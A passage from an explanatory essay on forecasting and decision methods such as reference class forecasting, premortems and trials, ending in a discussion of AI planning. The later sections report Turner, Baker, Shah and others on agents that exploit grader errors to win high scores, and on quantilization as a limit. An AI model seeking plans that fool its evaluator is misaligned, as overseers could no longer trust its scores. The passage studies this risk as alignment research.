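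The choice can also reverse while the weights stay the same. Adding ratings from different selves assumes that they use the same scale. Arntzenius points out that this is doubtful even for desirability at two different times, since preferences alone may not fix a common scale. Suppose the emigrant would just become more enthusiastic, so that his later rating of 90 is equivalent to 75 on his present scale. Emigrating is then worth 3 + 12 + 45 = 60, and he should stay.

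Pettigrew's method makes the disagreement between the selves explicit, which is an advantage over asking whether the emigrant would be glad of his choice, since he might well be glad either way. But someone still has to choose the weights, usually the present self. If two people agree on every rating in the table but disagree on the weights, learning more about life abroad may not settle the matter.

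### Preferences that adapt to what is available

Sometimes a person comes to approve of an outcome because nothing better is available. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides, without learning anything about them, that they are sour. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation and says it happens without the person noticing. He distinguishes it from deliberately learning to value what one has, which needn't involve belittling what one can't have.

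Elster distinguishes adaptation from learning by asking whether a preference reverses when the missing option returns. Suppose someone who moved to the country now dislikes cities. If her dislike comes from experience of both, she will still prefer the country when she can afford a flat in town. Her preference is likely to reverse if she disliked cities only because she couldn't afford to live in one.

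Only some of what people call adaptation makes the later judgement less reliable. The dialysis patients may have rated their lives above healthy people's predictions because they felt better than expected. But some may have lowered their standard for a good life, or decided that the travel they had given up was never worth much. A patient could say she is content and still be willing to give up a great deal for a working kidney, so her contentment wouldn't show that the loss was small.

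People can also easily call a preference adaptive just because it surprises them. Harman notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects this explanation of why some deaf people prefer their own lives to hearing ones. Harman agrees that these preferences are not misguided, because people can reasonably value the traits that shaped them. But she denies that the preferences show deafness is as good as hearing. A critic who dismisses such preferences as adaptive would need evidence of how they arose, not just disagreement with them.

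### Which later judgements count?

An agent should adopt a predicted later judgement to the extent that it will result from true information or direct experience of the thing being judged. For example, a coffee drinker's opinion after the first sip should replace his opinion before it. Such information and experience help the agent judge by standards it already has. Accordingly, Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's reflection principle as about learning or other favourable changes in belief.

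The agent should discount the later judgement to the extent that it will result from forgetting, manipulation or adaptation to a loss. The later self's approval of how its opinion came about is not a sufficient test. Pettigrew discusses this problem for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice designed to steer people towards one option. A common test of a nudge is whether the people it steers would judge it legitimate. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein object that a nudge can lead someone into an experience that changes their values, and that the person may then approve of the nudge only because their values changed.

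Ignoring every approval that depends on having made the choice would be too strict, since people who come to love coffee do so only because they tried it. Whether to defer depends on whether the choice has shown the agent something about the option or has only changed the agent. Often a choice does both, as in Harman's example of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She expects that service would make her tougher and more respectful of authority, and that she would come to value these traits, though she now likes her tendency to challenge authority. She concludes that her later approval wouldn't be a good reason to join.

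To see how the conditions conflict, suppose a recruit rates joining the military at 40 and staying a civilian at 65, but predicts that after a few years of service she would rate joining at 85. The 45-point increase has three sources.

| Source of the increase | Points |
|---|---|
| Discovering that she enjoys the exercise and company | 20 |
| Coming to value discipline and obedience | 15 |
| Deciding that the orchestra she had to leave was no loss | 10 |

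She should count the 20 points in full. If she expects to make this discovery, her present rating should already include them and be 60 instead of 40. She should leave out the 10 points if she would rejoin the orchestra as soon as her evenings were free, but if she really stopped missing it, some of those points would be a real gain.

That leaves the 15 points from her new values. Joining is worth 60 without them and 75 with them, so she should join only if she gives them more than a third of their full weight. If the recruiters were honest about how training changes people, and she would welcome becoming more disciplined, she has some reason to give these points weight. If the training worked by exhausting recruits and cutting them off from friends who might disagree, she would have good reason to ignore the points, even though she would approve of the training afterwards.

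Her estimates of the separate sources will be rough, but she can check some of them. A trial weekend would show her whether she likes the exercise and company, and would probably be too short to change what she values. She could also talk to people who served and then returned to civilian life, since they have experienced both. She would need to include some who left early as well as some who stayed for years, because those who stayed longest are probably the ones the training suited or changed the most.

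## Which methods bring forecasts closer to results?

Different errors need different methods. A trial weekend could show the recruit how much she would enjoy military life. But a city can't try out a tram line before building it, and trying out a fund doesn't help an investor notice that its manager might be a fraud.

| Error | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged likelihoods | Forecast from similar past cases | Finding enough comparable cases |
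| Overlooked outcomes | Imagine that the plan has failed | Time, and sometimes support for the plan |
| Misjudged tastes | Ask someone who has just had the experience, or try a small version | Misleading reports, or the price of the trial |
| Any error that recurs | Record forecasts and results, then correct new forecasts | Years of record-keeping |

### Forecasting from similar past cases

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's results from those of similar finished projects instead of from the planner's account of the project. Kahneman and Tversky developed it as a remedy for the planning fallacy. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, describes three steps. The forecaster chooses a group of similar finished projects, finds the distribution of their results, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution.

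Suppose a city's engineers estimate that a tram line will cost £200 million, and its benefits are worth £260 million. A forecaster finds ten earlier tram lines and divides each one's final cost by its estimated cost. The ratios are 0.95, 1.00, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.40, 1.60, 1.90 and 2.50.

| Figure from the past lines | Ratio | Cost of the new line |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the lines cost less than this | 1.25 | £250 million |
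| Average | 1.40 | £280 million |
| Eight lines in ten cost no more than this | 1.60 | £320 million |

The average is higher than the midpoint because the worst overruns are much larger than the best savings. The city should base its decision on the average, which implies a loss of £20 million. If it used the midpoint, it would expect a gain of £10 million and build the line.

The forecaster doesn't need to know why the earlier lines went over budget. Those lines' final costs already include the effects of honest optimism, deliberate understatement and selection, so the correction covers all three as long as they affect the new line about equally. But multiplying every estimate by 1.4 doesn't change how tram lines rank by cost, so the method is more useful for deciding whether to build a tram line at all, or a road instead, than for choosing between two tram lines.

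Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. A study for the Treasury had found that 50 large projects from the previous 20 years had cost an average of 38% more than estimated. Park found an average overrun of 5% among 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. Transport officials aim for half of all projects to stay within budget, and 62% of the 39 did. If the true rate were 50%, chance alone would produce a rate at least as high as 62% about one time in ten, so the budgets were roughly as reliable as officials intended.

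Park also examined 68 American projects whose planners used a different method. The American budgets included a larger reserve, which should have been enough for 70% of projects, but only 53% stayed within budget. That shortfall is too large to be due to chance. The comparison makes it less likely that British forecasts improved only because construction methods did.

The size of the British improvement is less certain. The 38% comes from a separate study that covered many kinds of public project, while Park's figure covers only transport. Park's data also leave out cancelled and unfinished projects, which may include the worst ones. One unfinished project was High Speed 2, a railway the government launched in 2011. Its estimated cost rose from £50 billion to £106 billion by 2020, according to *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making* (Moran and Shreedhar,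 2024).

Individual projects also remained hard to predict. The overruns in Park's British sample had a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points, and final costs ranged from 58% below the estimate to 176% above it. A city building one tram line therefore still needs a reserve, even if its forecasting method is right on average.

A reserve can raise the final cost, because builders are more likely to spend money that is already in the budget. Park also notes that planners may make their estimates more optimistic once they know that someone will adjust them. Flyvbjerg doubted in 2006 that the method could work against deliberate understatement, whereas Kahneman thought it could if an independent body did the checking. Park takes the British results as support for Kahneman's view, though they don't show how much of the original bias was deliberate.

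Choosing the class is the hardest step. Suppose the new tram line needs a tunnel, and the earlier lines with tunnels had ratios of 1.30, 1.60, 1.90 and 2.50. They average 1.83, which puts the cost at £365 million. The six lines without tunnels averaged 1.12, so someone who assumed the tunnel didn't matter much could put the cost at £223 million and argue for building the line. The cases in a narrow class are more relevant, but there are fewer of them, so one case can change the average a lot. Without the worst tunnel line, the tunnel average would fall from 1.83 to 1.60.

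A planner who wants approval can choose whichever class gives the lowest cost estimate, so it is safer to fix the classes before anyone proposes a project. Britain's Department for Transport did this in 2004, dividing transport schemes into groups with statistically similar risks of overrun. As a design becomes more detailed, information about the project itself becomes more useful than its class. A later study for the department recommends using standard corrections for rail projects at an early stage, then replacing them with a detailed assessment of the project's own risks.

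### Imagining that the plan has failed

Past cases help least with an outcome that nobody has thought of. The psychologist Gary Klein proposed finding such outcomes with an exercise he called a premortem. As Klein (2007) explains in *Performing a Project Premortem*, the leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, especially those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until they have shared them all, and the project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

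In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long opening meeting pointed out that the program would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers had already written a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

Klein supports the premortem with a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. According to Collins in *The premortem*, people in that study generated about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened, but the researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons. If someone lists 13 reasons instead of 10, the three extra ones may all be bad. So the study doesn't show that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", as Klein and many others have said.

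Later experiments give better support. Gallop and Bischoff (2016) asked 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Collins reports that they randomly assigned people to teams, which had 45 minutes to use either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Experts who didn't know which method a team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding the serious problems that the real project's planners had missed. Dickinson (2018) reports in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk* that, in another experiment with 111 auditors, a premortem produced more and better ideas about possible fraud than brainstorming did.

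Premortems also make people less confident. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among students assessing a response to a computer security breach. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident in the plan, and vividly imagining a failure could make it seem more likely than it is.

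A premortem may also fail to change what people do. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, pursued health goals or solved word puzzles. Those who did a premortem became less confident, but they tended to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. They were no more likely than others to take action to improve their results. Participants worked alone on small personal tasks, whereas in Klein's version a manager has the job of changing the plan.

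A premortem produces possible outcomes without probabilities, so the agent has to estimate the probabilities separately. In a premortem, the builder from the earlier example might think of contaminated soil, but wouldn't learn that the chance of it is 5%. Knowing that chance, the builder can work out what a soil test is worth. A test before signing the contract would let the builder turn down a contaminated site and avoid a 5% chance of losing 200, so it is worth buying at any price below 10.

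Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who recommend premortems for government strategy, warn that news of a premortem could leak and undermine support for the plan. Participants could also use the exercise to weaken the plan, or delay it while trying to remove every risk. Miller and Rosenblum therefore hold premortems quietly with a trusted group and keep no written record, which means nobody can later compare the problems the group predicted with the result.

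### Asking someone who has just had the experience

People usually predict how much they will like something by imagining it. They could instead ask someone who has just experienced it, which psychologists call surrogation. Gilbert and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* with women about to go on a five-minute speed date. Some women saw the man's photograph and a short profile. Others saw only how much another student had enjoyed a date with the same man, on a scale from 1 to 100, according to Time.

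The women who saw only the rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. The same thing happened when 88 students predicted how they would feel about being evaluated by another student. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports that participants were "30 to 60 percent more likely" to predict accurately this way, but that figure doesn't show how large the remaining errors were. The speed-dating result comes from only 25 women. The researchers' summary for the National Science Foundation reports that they later replicated the findings in Korea and found that strangers' reports were as useful as friends' reports.

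The rating helped more than the profile, although participants expected the opposite. Students at the same university may react to the same man in much the same way, even though people tend to think of themselves as unusual. The method works less well when tastes differ more.

Let $X$ be your rating of an experience and $Y$ a stranger's rating of the same experience. Suppose both have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and their correlation is $\rho$. If you use the stranger's rating as your forecast, the average squared error is

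$$E[(X-Y)^2]=2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If you ignore the stranger and predict the average rating for experiences of this kind, the average squared error is $\sigma^2$. Copying one stranger's rating is therefore better only if the correlation is above 0.5. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) when $\sigma$ is 20.

| Forecast | Similar tastes ($\rho=0.8$) | Different tastes ($\rho=0.3$) |
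|---|---|---|
| Average for this kind of experience | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| One stranger's rating | 12.6 | 23.7 |
| One stranger's rating, after shrinkage | 12.0 | 19.1 |
| Average of ten strangers' ratings | 9.4 | 17.5 |

When people's tastes differ, predicting your enjoyment from strangers' ratings leaves a typical error of 16.7 points, even with an unlimited number of strangers. Someone who can predict their own enjoyment to within 15 points would do better to rely on their imagination. They can also look for strangers whose past ratings resemble their own, which raises the correlation between the strangers' ratings and theirs.

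The best time to ask people about an experience is during it or soon after, before memory distorts their answers. The people asked should include some who gave it up.

### Trials and reversible choices

A trial gives the agent direct evidence about their own tastes. Suppose a woman is offered a job in another city. She thinks there is a 50% chance that she will like living there, which would make moving 60 better than staying, and a 50% chance that she will hate it, which would make moving 80 worse. On average, moving is 10 worse than staying (0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 80 = −10), so without more information she should stay.

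She could first spend a month in the city, which would subtract 5 from the plan's value. If she learns for certain during that month whether she would like living there, she will move only if she would. Her plan is then worth 0.5 × 60 − 5 = 25. Her choice is worth 0 without the trial and 30 with it, before subtracting the 5, so the trial's information is worth 30.

Real trials can mislead. If the trial month is right 80% of the time, a good month raises her chance of liking the city to 80%. Moving after a good month is then worth 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 80 = 32. Half of all months will be good, so the plan is worth 16 − 5 = 11 after subtracting 5 for the trial. If the month were right less than about 64% of the time, the trial wouldn't be worth doing. No trial is worth doing if she would make the same choice whatever the result.

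The error in a trial may also be systematic. She can't learn what winter is like from a month in summer, and she may overestimate how much an unfamiliar language will bother her if a month is too short for her to adapt. If she tries several cities and picks the one she liked most, she may be choosing the city where she had the luckiest month.

Being able to reverse a choice is useful for the same reason. Suppose she could move back soon after discovering that she hated the city, and end up only 20 worse off than if she had never moved. Moving straight away would then be worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. A perfectly reliable trial month would still be slightly better, but if moving back left her less than 10 worse off, she should skip the trial and move. This assumes she would actually move back, and the evidence on cooling-off periods suggests that people often don't use a right to reverse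 a choice.

### Keeping a record of forecasts and results

An agent that makes many similar plans can use its own past plans as the reference class. Before starting each plan, it writes down its foresight evaluation, the main probabilities and what will count as success, and it adds the result afterwards. The record below covers eight plans.

| Forecast | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
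| Result | 38 | 36 | 52 | 38 | 54 | 48 | 72 | 62 |

The forecasts average 60 and the results average 50. Subtracting 10 from every forecast would make the averages equal, but the error varied with the size of the forecast. The three highest forecasts were too high by an average of 19, while the three lowest were too low by an average of 2.

Regression finds the straight line that best predicts results from forecasts. Its slope is the sum of the products of the two deviations from their averages, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of the forecasts:

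$$b=\frac{\sum (F-\bar F)(R-\bar R)}{\sum (F-\bar F)^2}=\frac{1400}{2800}=0.5$$

The line passes through the two averages, so the corrected forecast is 50 + 0.5 × (F − 60), or 20 + 0.5F. A new plan with a forecast of 85 has a corrected value of 62.5. This is shrinkage again, but the agent has used its results to estimate how much to shrink, without having to know how noisy its forecasts are.

With only eight plans, the slope is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the new plan's result could easily be anywhere from 38 to 87. The correction reduces the typical error on the eight plans from 15.6 to 7.4, but this overstates the improvement because the agent fitted the line to those same results. A fair test would use the line to predict the results of the next few plans.

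The record contains only plans that the agent carried out. This does not bias the correction if the agent chose plans by their written forecasts alone, because chosen plans with a forecast of 80 are then no different on average from rejected plans with the same forecast. The corrected forecasts will therefore also account for the optimizer's curse. But if the agent chose partly on a hunch that it left out of the forecast, and its hunches are often right, the line will overestimate the value of rejected plans. A record with no forecasts below 70 also provides little evidence about a plan with a forecast of 40.

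Writing forecasts down prevents people from misremembering them later. *I Knew It Would Happen* reports that, in the study of President Nixon's 1972 visits, people remembered giving probabilities that implied they had seldom been very surprised by the outcomes.

A biased hindsight evaluation can still distort the recorded results. Suppose the agent remembers every result as halfway between its actual value and its forecast value. The slope then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the corrected value of the new plan rises from 62.5 to about 74, because the correction now predicts how good the agent will remember the result being, rather than how good it will be. Ratings made during the experience reduce this problem, and using costs or completion dates as the measure of results avoids most of it.

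Some kinds of plan come up too rarely for an agent's own record to help. Few people choose a career or a country to live in more than a handful of times, so they have to rely on other people's results. A record also misleads when conditions change. A builder's record from years of steady prices will make cost forecasts too low when the price of steel doubles. The agent can give recent plans more weight, but that leaves it with less evidence.

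### Would accurate forecasts weaken motivation?

People might work harder on a plan if they overestimate its chances, so correcting their forecasts could make them less likely to succeed. Suppose a founder can start a business that costs 55 and pays 100 if it succeeds. With an accurate forecast, she would have a 50% chance of success, so the business would be worth −5 on average and she would turn it down. If she believed her chance was 80%, she would work harder and raise her true chance to 60%. The business would then be worth 5 on average, so her mistake would leave her better off.

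But the same founder would also overestimate worse businesses. If a business has a 30% chance of success and she overestimates it by 30 percentage points, she expects to gain 5 and starts the business. Even if her extra effort raises the true chance to 40%, she loses 15 on average. Optimism can help her carry out a plan, but it makes her worse at choosing one. When choosing, she should estimate her chance of success if she works hard, and then decide whether she will work that hard.

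An organisation can separate the two tasks more easily by using different figures for different purposes. In a report on Edinburgh's tram, the consultancy Oxford Global Projects separates the questions of whether a project is economically worthwhile, whether it is affordable, and what targets to set. The city in the earlier example could use a figure of £280 million when deciding whether to build a tram line. If it went ahead, it could set aside £320 million and still give the builders a target of £250 million. The builders would be less likely to spend the reserve if they didn't control it.

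There is little direct evidence on how much accurate forecasts reduce effort. In Gandhi's studies, premortems lowered people's confidence without detectably changing whether they acted. However, the actions were small, such as doing some research or updating a prediction, so the result may not apply to a founder who must work for years. When a plan's result doesn't depend on effort, as with buying shares in a large company, the agent has no motivation to protect and loses nothing by forecasting accurately.

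## Should an agent search for the plan it rates highest?

An agent must decide how many plans to evaluate as well as how to evaluate each one. One option is to score every plan it could carry out and choose the one with the highest score, which programmers call argmax. In a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker, Turner argues that nobody should design a powerful AI system to choose plans this way. The case for argmax is that considering each additional plan seems harmless if it uses no extra resources, since an agent that doesn't like the new plan can keep the old one.

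### The argument against argmax

Turner and Baker imagine an AI system that is supposed to make diamonds. It has a grader that scores each plan by how many diamonds the plan is likely to produce. Their argument has four steps.

1. The grader makes errors, so some plans score higher than they deserve.
2. If the agent can do many things over a long period, its possible plans include some that the grader overrates by more than any sound plan is worth.
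3. Argmax chooses the plan with the highest score, whatever the reason for the score.
4. So argmax chooses a plan that the grader badly overrates.

The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent with ten possible actions at each of 20 steps has $10^{20}$ plans. If the grader wrongly gives a high rating to only one plan in a trillion, it still does so for 100 million plans.

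This conclusion goes further than the optimizer's curse, because an option chosen using ordinary noisy estimates tends to be worth less than its estimate but is usually still better than a random one. Search does harm only if the highest scores come mostly from large errors. Suppose that plans have true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the grader scores them all perfectly except for one in 100,000, which it scores at 100 when it is worth −50. The agent draws some plans at random and carries out the one with the highest score.

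| Plans considered | Chance that at least one fools the grader | Average score of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 13 | −1.3 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 65 | −30 |

The average score keeps rising as the search widens, but the true value peaks at around 600 plans and then falls sharply. Anyone who saw only the scores would think the widest search worked best.

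The argument depends heavily on the claim that badly overrated plans exist, which Turner and Baker defend with examples. In one, a panel of enhanced humans studies each plan for 5,000 years before grading it. Turner and Baker expect that some long sequence of actions would impair the panel's thinking and make it give the plan an enormous rating. In another, the grader predicts the state of the world in 100 years and counts the diamonds. This grader might overrate a plan that produces a lot of diamonds just in time for the count, or a plan whose effects it predicts wrongly. Turner and Baker expect the same problem when the goal is to plant flowers or move a single strawberry, so a simpler goal doesn't seem to help.

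Searching for the highest-rated plan can be harmless. One correspondent pointed out to Turner that if a grader gave a score of 1 to sitting in a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 to everything else, argmax would choose that plan. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to cases where people want the agent to find a good plan that they couldn't have specified themselves.

Shrinkage protects an agent only partly. An agent that knows plans are almost never worth more than 5 can dismiss a score of 100 as an error, but it would still accept a harmful plan that scored 4.5. Turner and Baker quote a warning that a very wide search will also find any large flaws in the prior that the agent uses for shrinkage.

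### Wanting to work hard and wanting to be judged hard-working

Turner and Baker contrast two ways in which a mother might change a son who misbehaves at school. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would judge to be working hard and behaving well. At first he would act the same either way, because the easiest way to get her to judge him well is to work hard and behave well.

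The boy who cares about his mother's judgement learns more about how she judges. She has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates plans that involve spending time near him, so the boy works a little less and spends more time in the gym. If he became far more intelligent than her, he might find that drawing strange symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at a certain angle would make her rate his plan at 10 million instead of her usual 8 or 9. By his standard, which is her rating, this would be the best plan he had ever found.

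The boy who cares about hard work has no use for the symbols, because he can predict that drawing them won't get any work done. He can still make mistakes. Someone suggested to Turner that this boy might read about neuroscience and ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner agreed that he might, but argued that the boy wouldn't be looking for plans that fooled him, and would drop the idea if someone explained why the operation would fail. The other boy would still use the symbols if he learned why they fool his mother, because his plan depends on fooling her.

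In December 2022, Turner clarified that he was criticising agents whose main or only aim is a high score, not all agents that score their plans, as many readers had thought. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is not such an agent, because he wants to have fun. If his only aim were to find the plan he would rate as most fun, he would be satisfied with a plan that misled him into rating it highly and led to a dull day.

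Turner also sketched a program for an agent that wants diamonds. It starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, adopts one that it predicts will lead to more diamonds, and repeats until it finds no improvement. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this looked like an ordinary search guided by a grader. Turner replied that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans, as a vegan and a businessman do, because their past successes have trained them to think about different things. An agent that learned by making diamonds would think of better ways to make them, while one that learned by raising a grader's output would think of studying the grader.

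If Turner is right, the diamond-making agent is safer mainly because of the plans it generates, and those depend on how it was trained. Shah pointed out that anyone comparing the two designs would therefore have to explain how training would produce the right agent.

### Evaluating the search as well as the plans

An agent can evaluate its search method as well as its plans. One commenter imagined following an argmax agent's reasoning. The agent repeatedly asks what would happen if it carried out a certain plan, but never asks what would happen if it chose its plans by a certain method. If it did, it could predict that scoring every possible plan would lead it to one that its grader overrated, and it would reject that method as harmful to its own goals.

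In the earlier example, the agent can decide when to stop searching without knowing which plans it would overrate. It only needs to know that about one plan in 100,000 is of this kind and that choosing one loses about 50. It can then work out that it should stop after about 600 plans, which gives an average value of 2.8. If it thinks that only one plan in a million is of this kind, it will consider about 5,000 plans and get an average of 1.1. This tenfold underestimate lowers the average by 1.7, which is far less than the loss from searching without a limit.

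The agent's prediction about a search method can also be wrong. If it compared a huge number of methods, it might choose one whose value it had greatly overestimated, just as it might when choosing among plans. Comparing only a few methods makes this less likely. But an agent that underestimates how easily it can be fooled will also underestimate the danger of a wide search.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who took part in the discussion, worried that an agent that limits its search would lose to an agent with equal resources that doesn't. Turner thought the opposite, because an agent that considers every plan has to spend effort protecting its grader from the harmful plans its own search produces. The example partly supports both views, because an agent that considers 600 plans does better than one that considers 10, and much better than one that considers 100,000.

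### What is a better evaluation closer to?

A grader can only be said to overrate a plan relative to some standard other than its own score. Vivek Hebbar proposed that an agent ultimately cares about an ideal measure of value, which its grader only approximates. When the agent considers the plan "search widely and do whatever my grader scores highest", the grader can predict that this would lead to something with a high score and a low ideal value, so it gives the plan a low score. Hebbar's proposal also explains why an agent would want a better grader, since a closer approximation should lead to better results by the ideal measure.

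Wei Dai found Hebbar's account tempting but replied that he didn't know what his ideal was. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. He had first read about it in a blog, so it was unclear what he had been approximating before that. Wei Dai could also decide later that it was a bad ideal, and Hebbar's account doesn't cover what he would be doing then.

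He says he evaluates plans with a mixture of gut feeling, explicit reasoning, philosophy and earlier conclusions. He knows this process can go badly wrong because he has regretted things he once rated highly, and has seen other people do the same. He tries to improve it by looking for patterns in these mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas and talking to carefully chosen people.

Another participant replied to Hebbar by distinguishing foresight from hindsight evaluation, which doesn't require an ideal measure of value. The agent can use hindsight evaluation as a standard for everyday plans, but not for a plan that kills the agent or one that works by persuading the agent to approve of it.

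### Can a short search go badly wrong?

Turner said that he usually considers no more than three plans in a planning session, and that his mistakes tend to be small. Wei Dai replied that people often join cults or adopt destructive ideologies after considering far fewer ideas than a computer could. Turner attributed most of these cases to other people spreading ideas designed to win converts. Wei Dai thought many harmful ideologies came from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions for themselves.

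A risk that is small for each person can be large for a society. Suppose each person seriously considers ten new ideas a year, and one idea in 100,000 is both harmful and convincing. Over 50 years, a person has about a 0.5% chance of coming across one. In a country of ten million people, about 1,000 people will come across one every year, and some of them will persuade others. Wei Dai argued that an AI system as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as the society does. If so, it would face a risk as large as the society's.

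Turner said that this had raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but he still thought his main argument stood, because it concerned agents that search all plans or try to maximise a score. Wei Dai also compared the problem to charitable funding. Funders consider many proposals, some from people who would exaggerate to get money, and they try to make their evaluations harder to fool rather than conclude that grant-making can't work. Turner agreed that funders should do this, given the applicants they have, but said that someone designing a system from scratch shouldn't fill it with applicants who care only about getting funded.

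### Badly learned values

Shah agreed that the argument identifies a serious danger for systems that search a large space of plans for the highest score. He disagreed that giving an agent its own values avoids the danger, because the training could instil slightly wrong values. The mother might produce a boy who values doing difficult things that require hard work. He would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Someone training a diamond-making agent might mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones, reward the agent for it, and so teach it to make pictures.

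Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect. Two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. A person who loves sweets will still love them after losing one of the many habits that make up that preference, such as salivating on hearing the word. By contrast, a grader in an argmax system has to be right about every plan that could win, because a single large error can determine which plan is chosen.

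Shah replied that the danger in learned values is that the agent learns the wrong target, not that it lacks a habit. An agent that learned to value pretty, transparent rocks might make diamonds during training and fill the world with quartz later. He also argued that a grader doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors. Giving the grader the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan would help, because a plan to make a certain DNA sequence and release it into a pond is very hard to judge without knowing what the sequence is for. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent agent.

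A participant in an exchange with Shah argued that a score-seeking agent has two points of failure. Its designers must make it pursue the grader's score and also build a grader it can't exploit. For an agent with its own values, they only have to instil the right values. Shah accepted the count but thought both failures came from the same problem, the difficulty of accurately evaluating the plans an AI system produces. A trainer who could detect the picture of diamonds would avoid instilling the wrong value, and could use the same ability to build a better grader.

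Shah and the other participant largely agreed in the end. They thought that understanding an AI system's internal reasons for its decisions could make either design safe, and that neither design was obviously more promising. The other participant still leaned towards instilling values, because a score-seeking agent would always need an outside restraint. Shah leaned towards a grader for cases where people don't yet know what they want, since a grader can favour plans that help them find out.

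Turner and Shah settled less of their disagreement. Turner suggested they now differed mainly over how hard each design would be to get right. Shah didn't accept this summary, and said he still needed a clearer definition of a score-seeking agent to tell which step of Turner's argument he rejected. Turner said he didn't object to planning and had no method for getting the benefits of search without its risks. An agent with bad values would still be dangerous.

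### Quantilization

A designer can limit the damage from a bad grader without settling this dispute. Jessica Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed an agent that starts with a distribution of ordinary plans, such as those a competent person might come up with. The agent ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, which is the top 1% when $q = 0.01$.

Let $p(x)$ be the probability of plan $x$ in the ordinary distribution and $h(x)$ the harm it would do, which is never negative. Choosing from the best fraction, $T$, multiplies the probability of each plan in it by $1/q$ and reduces the probability of every other plan to zero. The expected harm is therefore

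$$\sum_{x \in T} \frac{p(x)}{q}\,h(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_x p(x)\,h(x).$$

With $q = 0.01$, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of choosing an ordinary plan at random. This bound holds however bad the grader is, because the agent is never more than 100 times as likely to choose a given plan as it would be if it chose at random.

In the earlier example, one ordinary plan in 100,000 fools the grader and does harm of 50, so the expected harm of an ordinary plan is 0.0005. The bound for $q = 0.01$ is 0.05. Every plan that fools the grader gets into the top 1%, so the agent chooses one of them one time in 1,000, and the expected harm is exactly 0.05, the most that the bound allows. The agent still does well on average.

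| Fraction $q$ | Chance of choosing a plan that fools the grader | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any ordinary plan) | 0.001% | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 2.8 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | −1.4 |
| 0.00001 | 100% | −50 |

If $q$ is too small, the agent chooses only plans that fool the grader and does worse than argmax over a modest number of plans. Setting a minimum score instead doesn't prevent this. An agent that accepted any plan scoring above 10 would always choose a harmful one.

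Because of the bound, the agent can't rely on finding exceptional plans. If a competent person would think of a brilliant plan once in a million attempts, an agent with $q = 0.01$ will choose it at most once in 10,000 attempts. Quantilization is better suited to tasks that ordinary plans sometimes accomplish than to tasks that need a discovery nobody is likely to make.

The bound is also weak if ordinary plans are dangerous. If 1% of them lead to disaster, an agent with $q = 0.01$ could cause a disaster every time. Repetition increases the danger too. An agent that takes a 0.1% risk 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one bad result, compared with 1% for someone who follows 1,000 ordinary plans from the example.

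The calculation also assumes that a plan does no more harm when the agent chooses it than when a person does. Selling a company's shares is harmless if one investor does it, but could cause a crash if thousands of copies of the same program do it at once.

Turner and Baker ask where the ordinary distribution would come from and how anyone would choose $q$. If all sequences of actions were equally likely, nearly all would achieve nothing, and there might be no $q$ for which most of the chosen plans produced diamonds. A distribution based on what people do avoids this problem, but an AI system would have to learn it from examples and might give too much probability to harmful plans that people rarely choose.

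### What happens when search gets stronger?

A common way to improve a language model's answers resembles quantilization. The model writes $n$ answers to a question, a learned grader scores them, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. An answer can be kept only if the model writes it, and the chance of that in $n$ attempts is at most $n$ times the chance in one attempt. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore has the same limit on expected harm as quantilization with $q = 0.01$.

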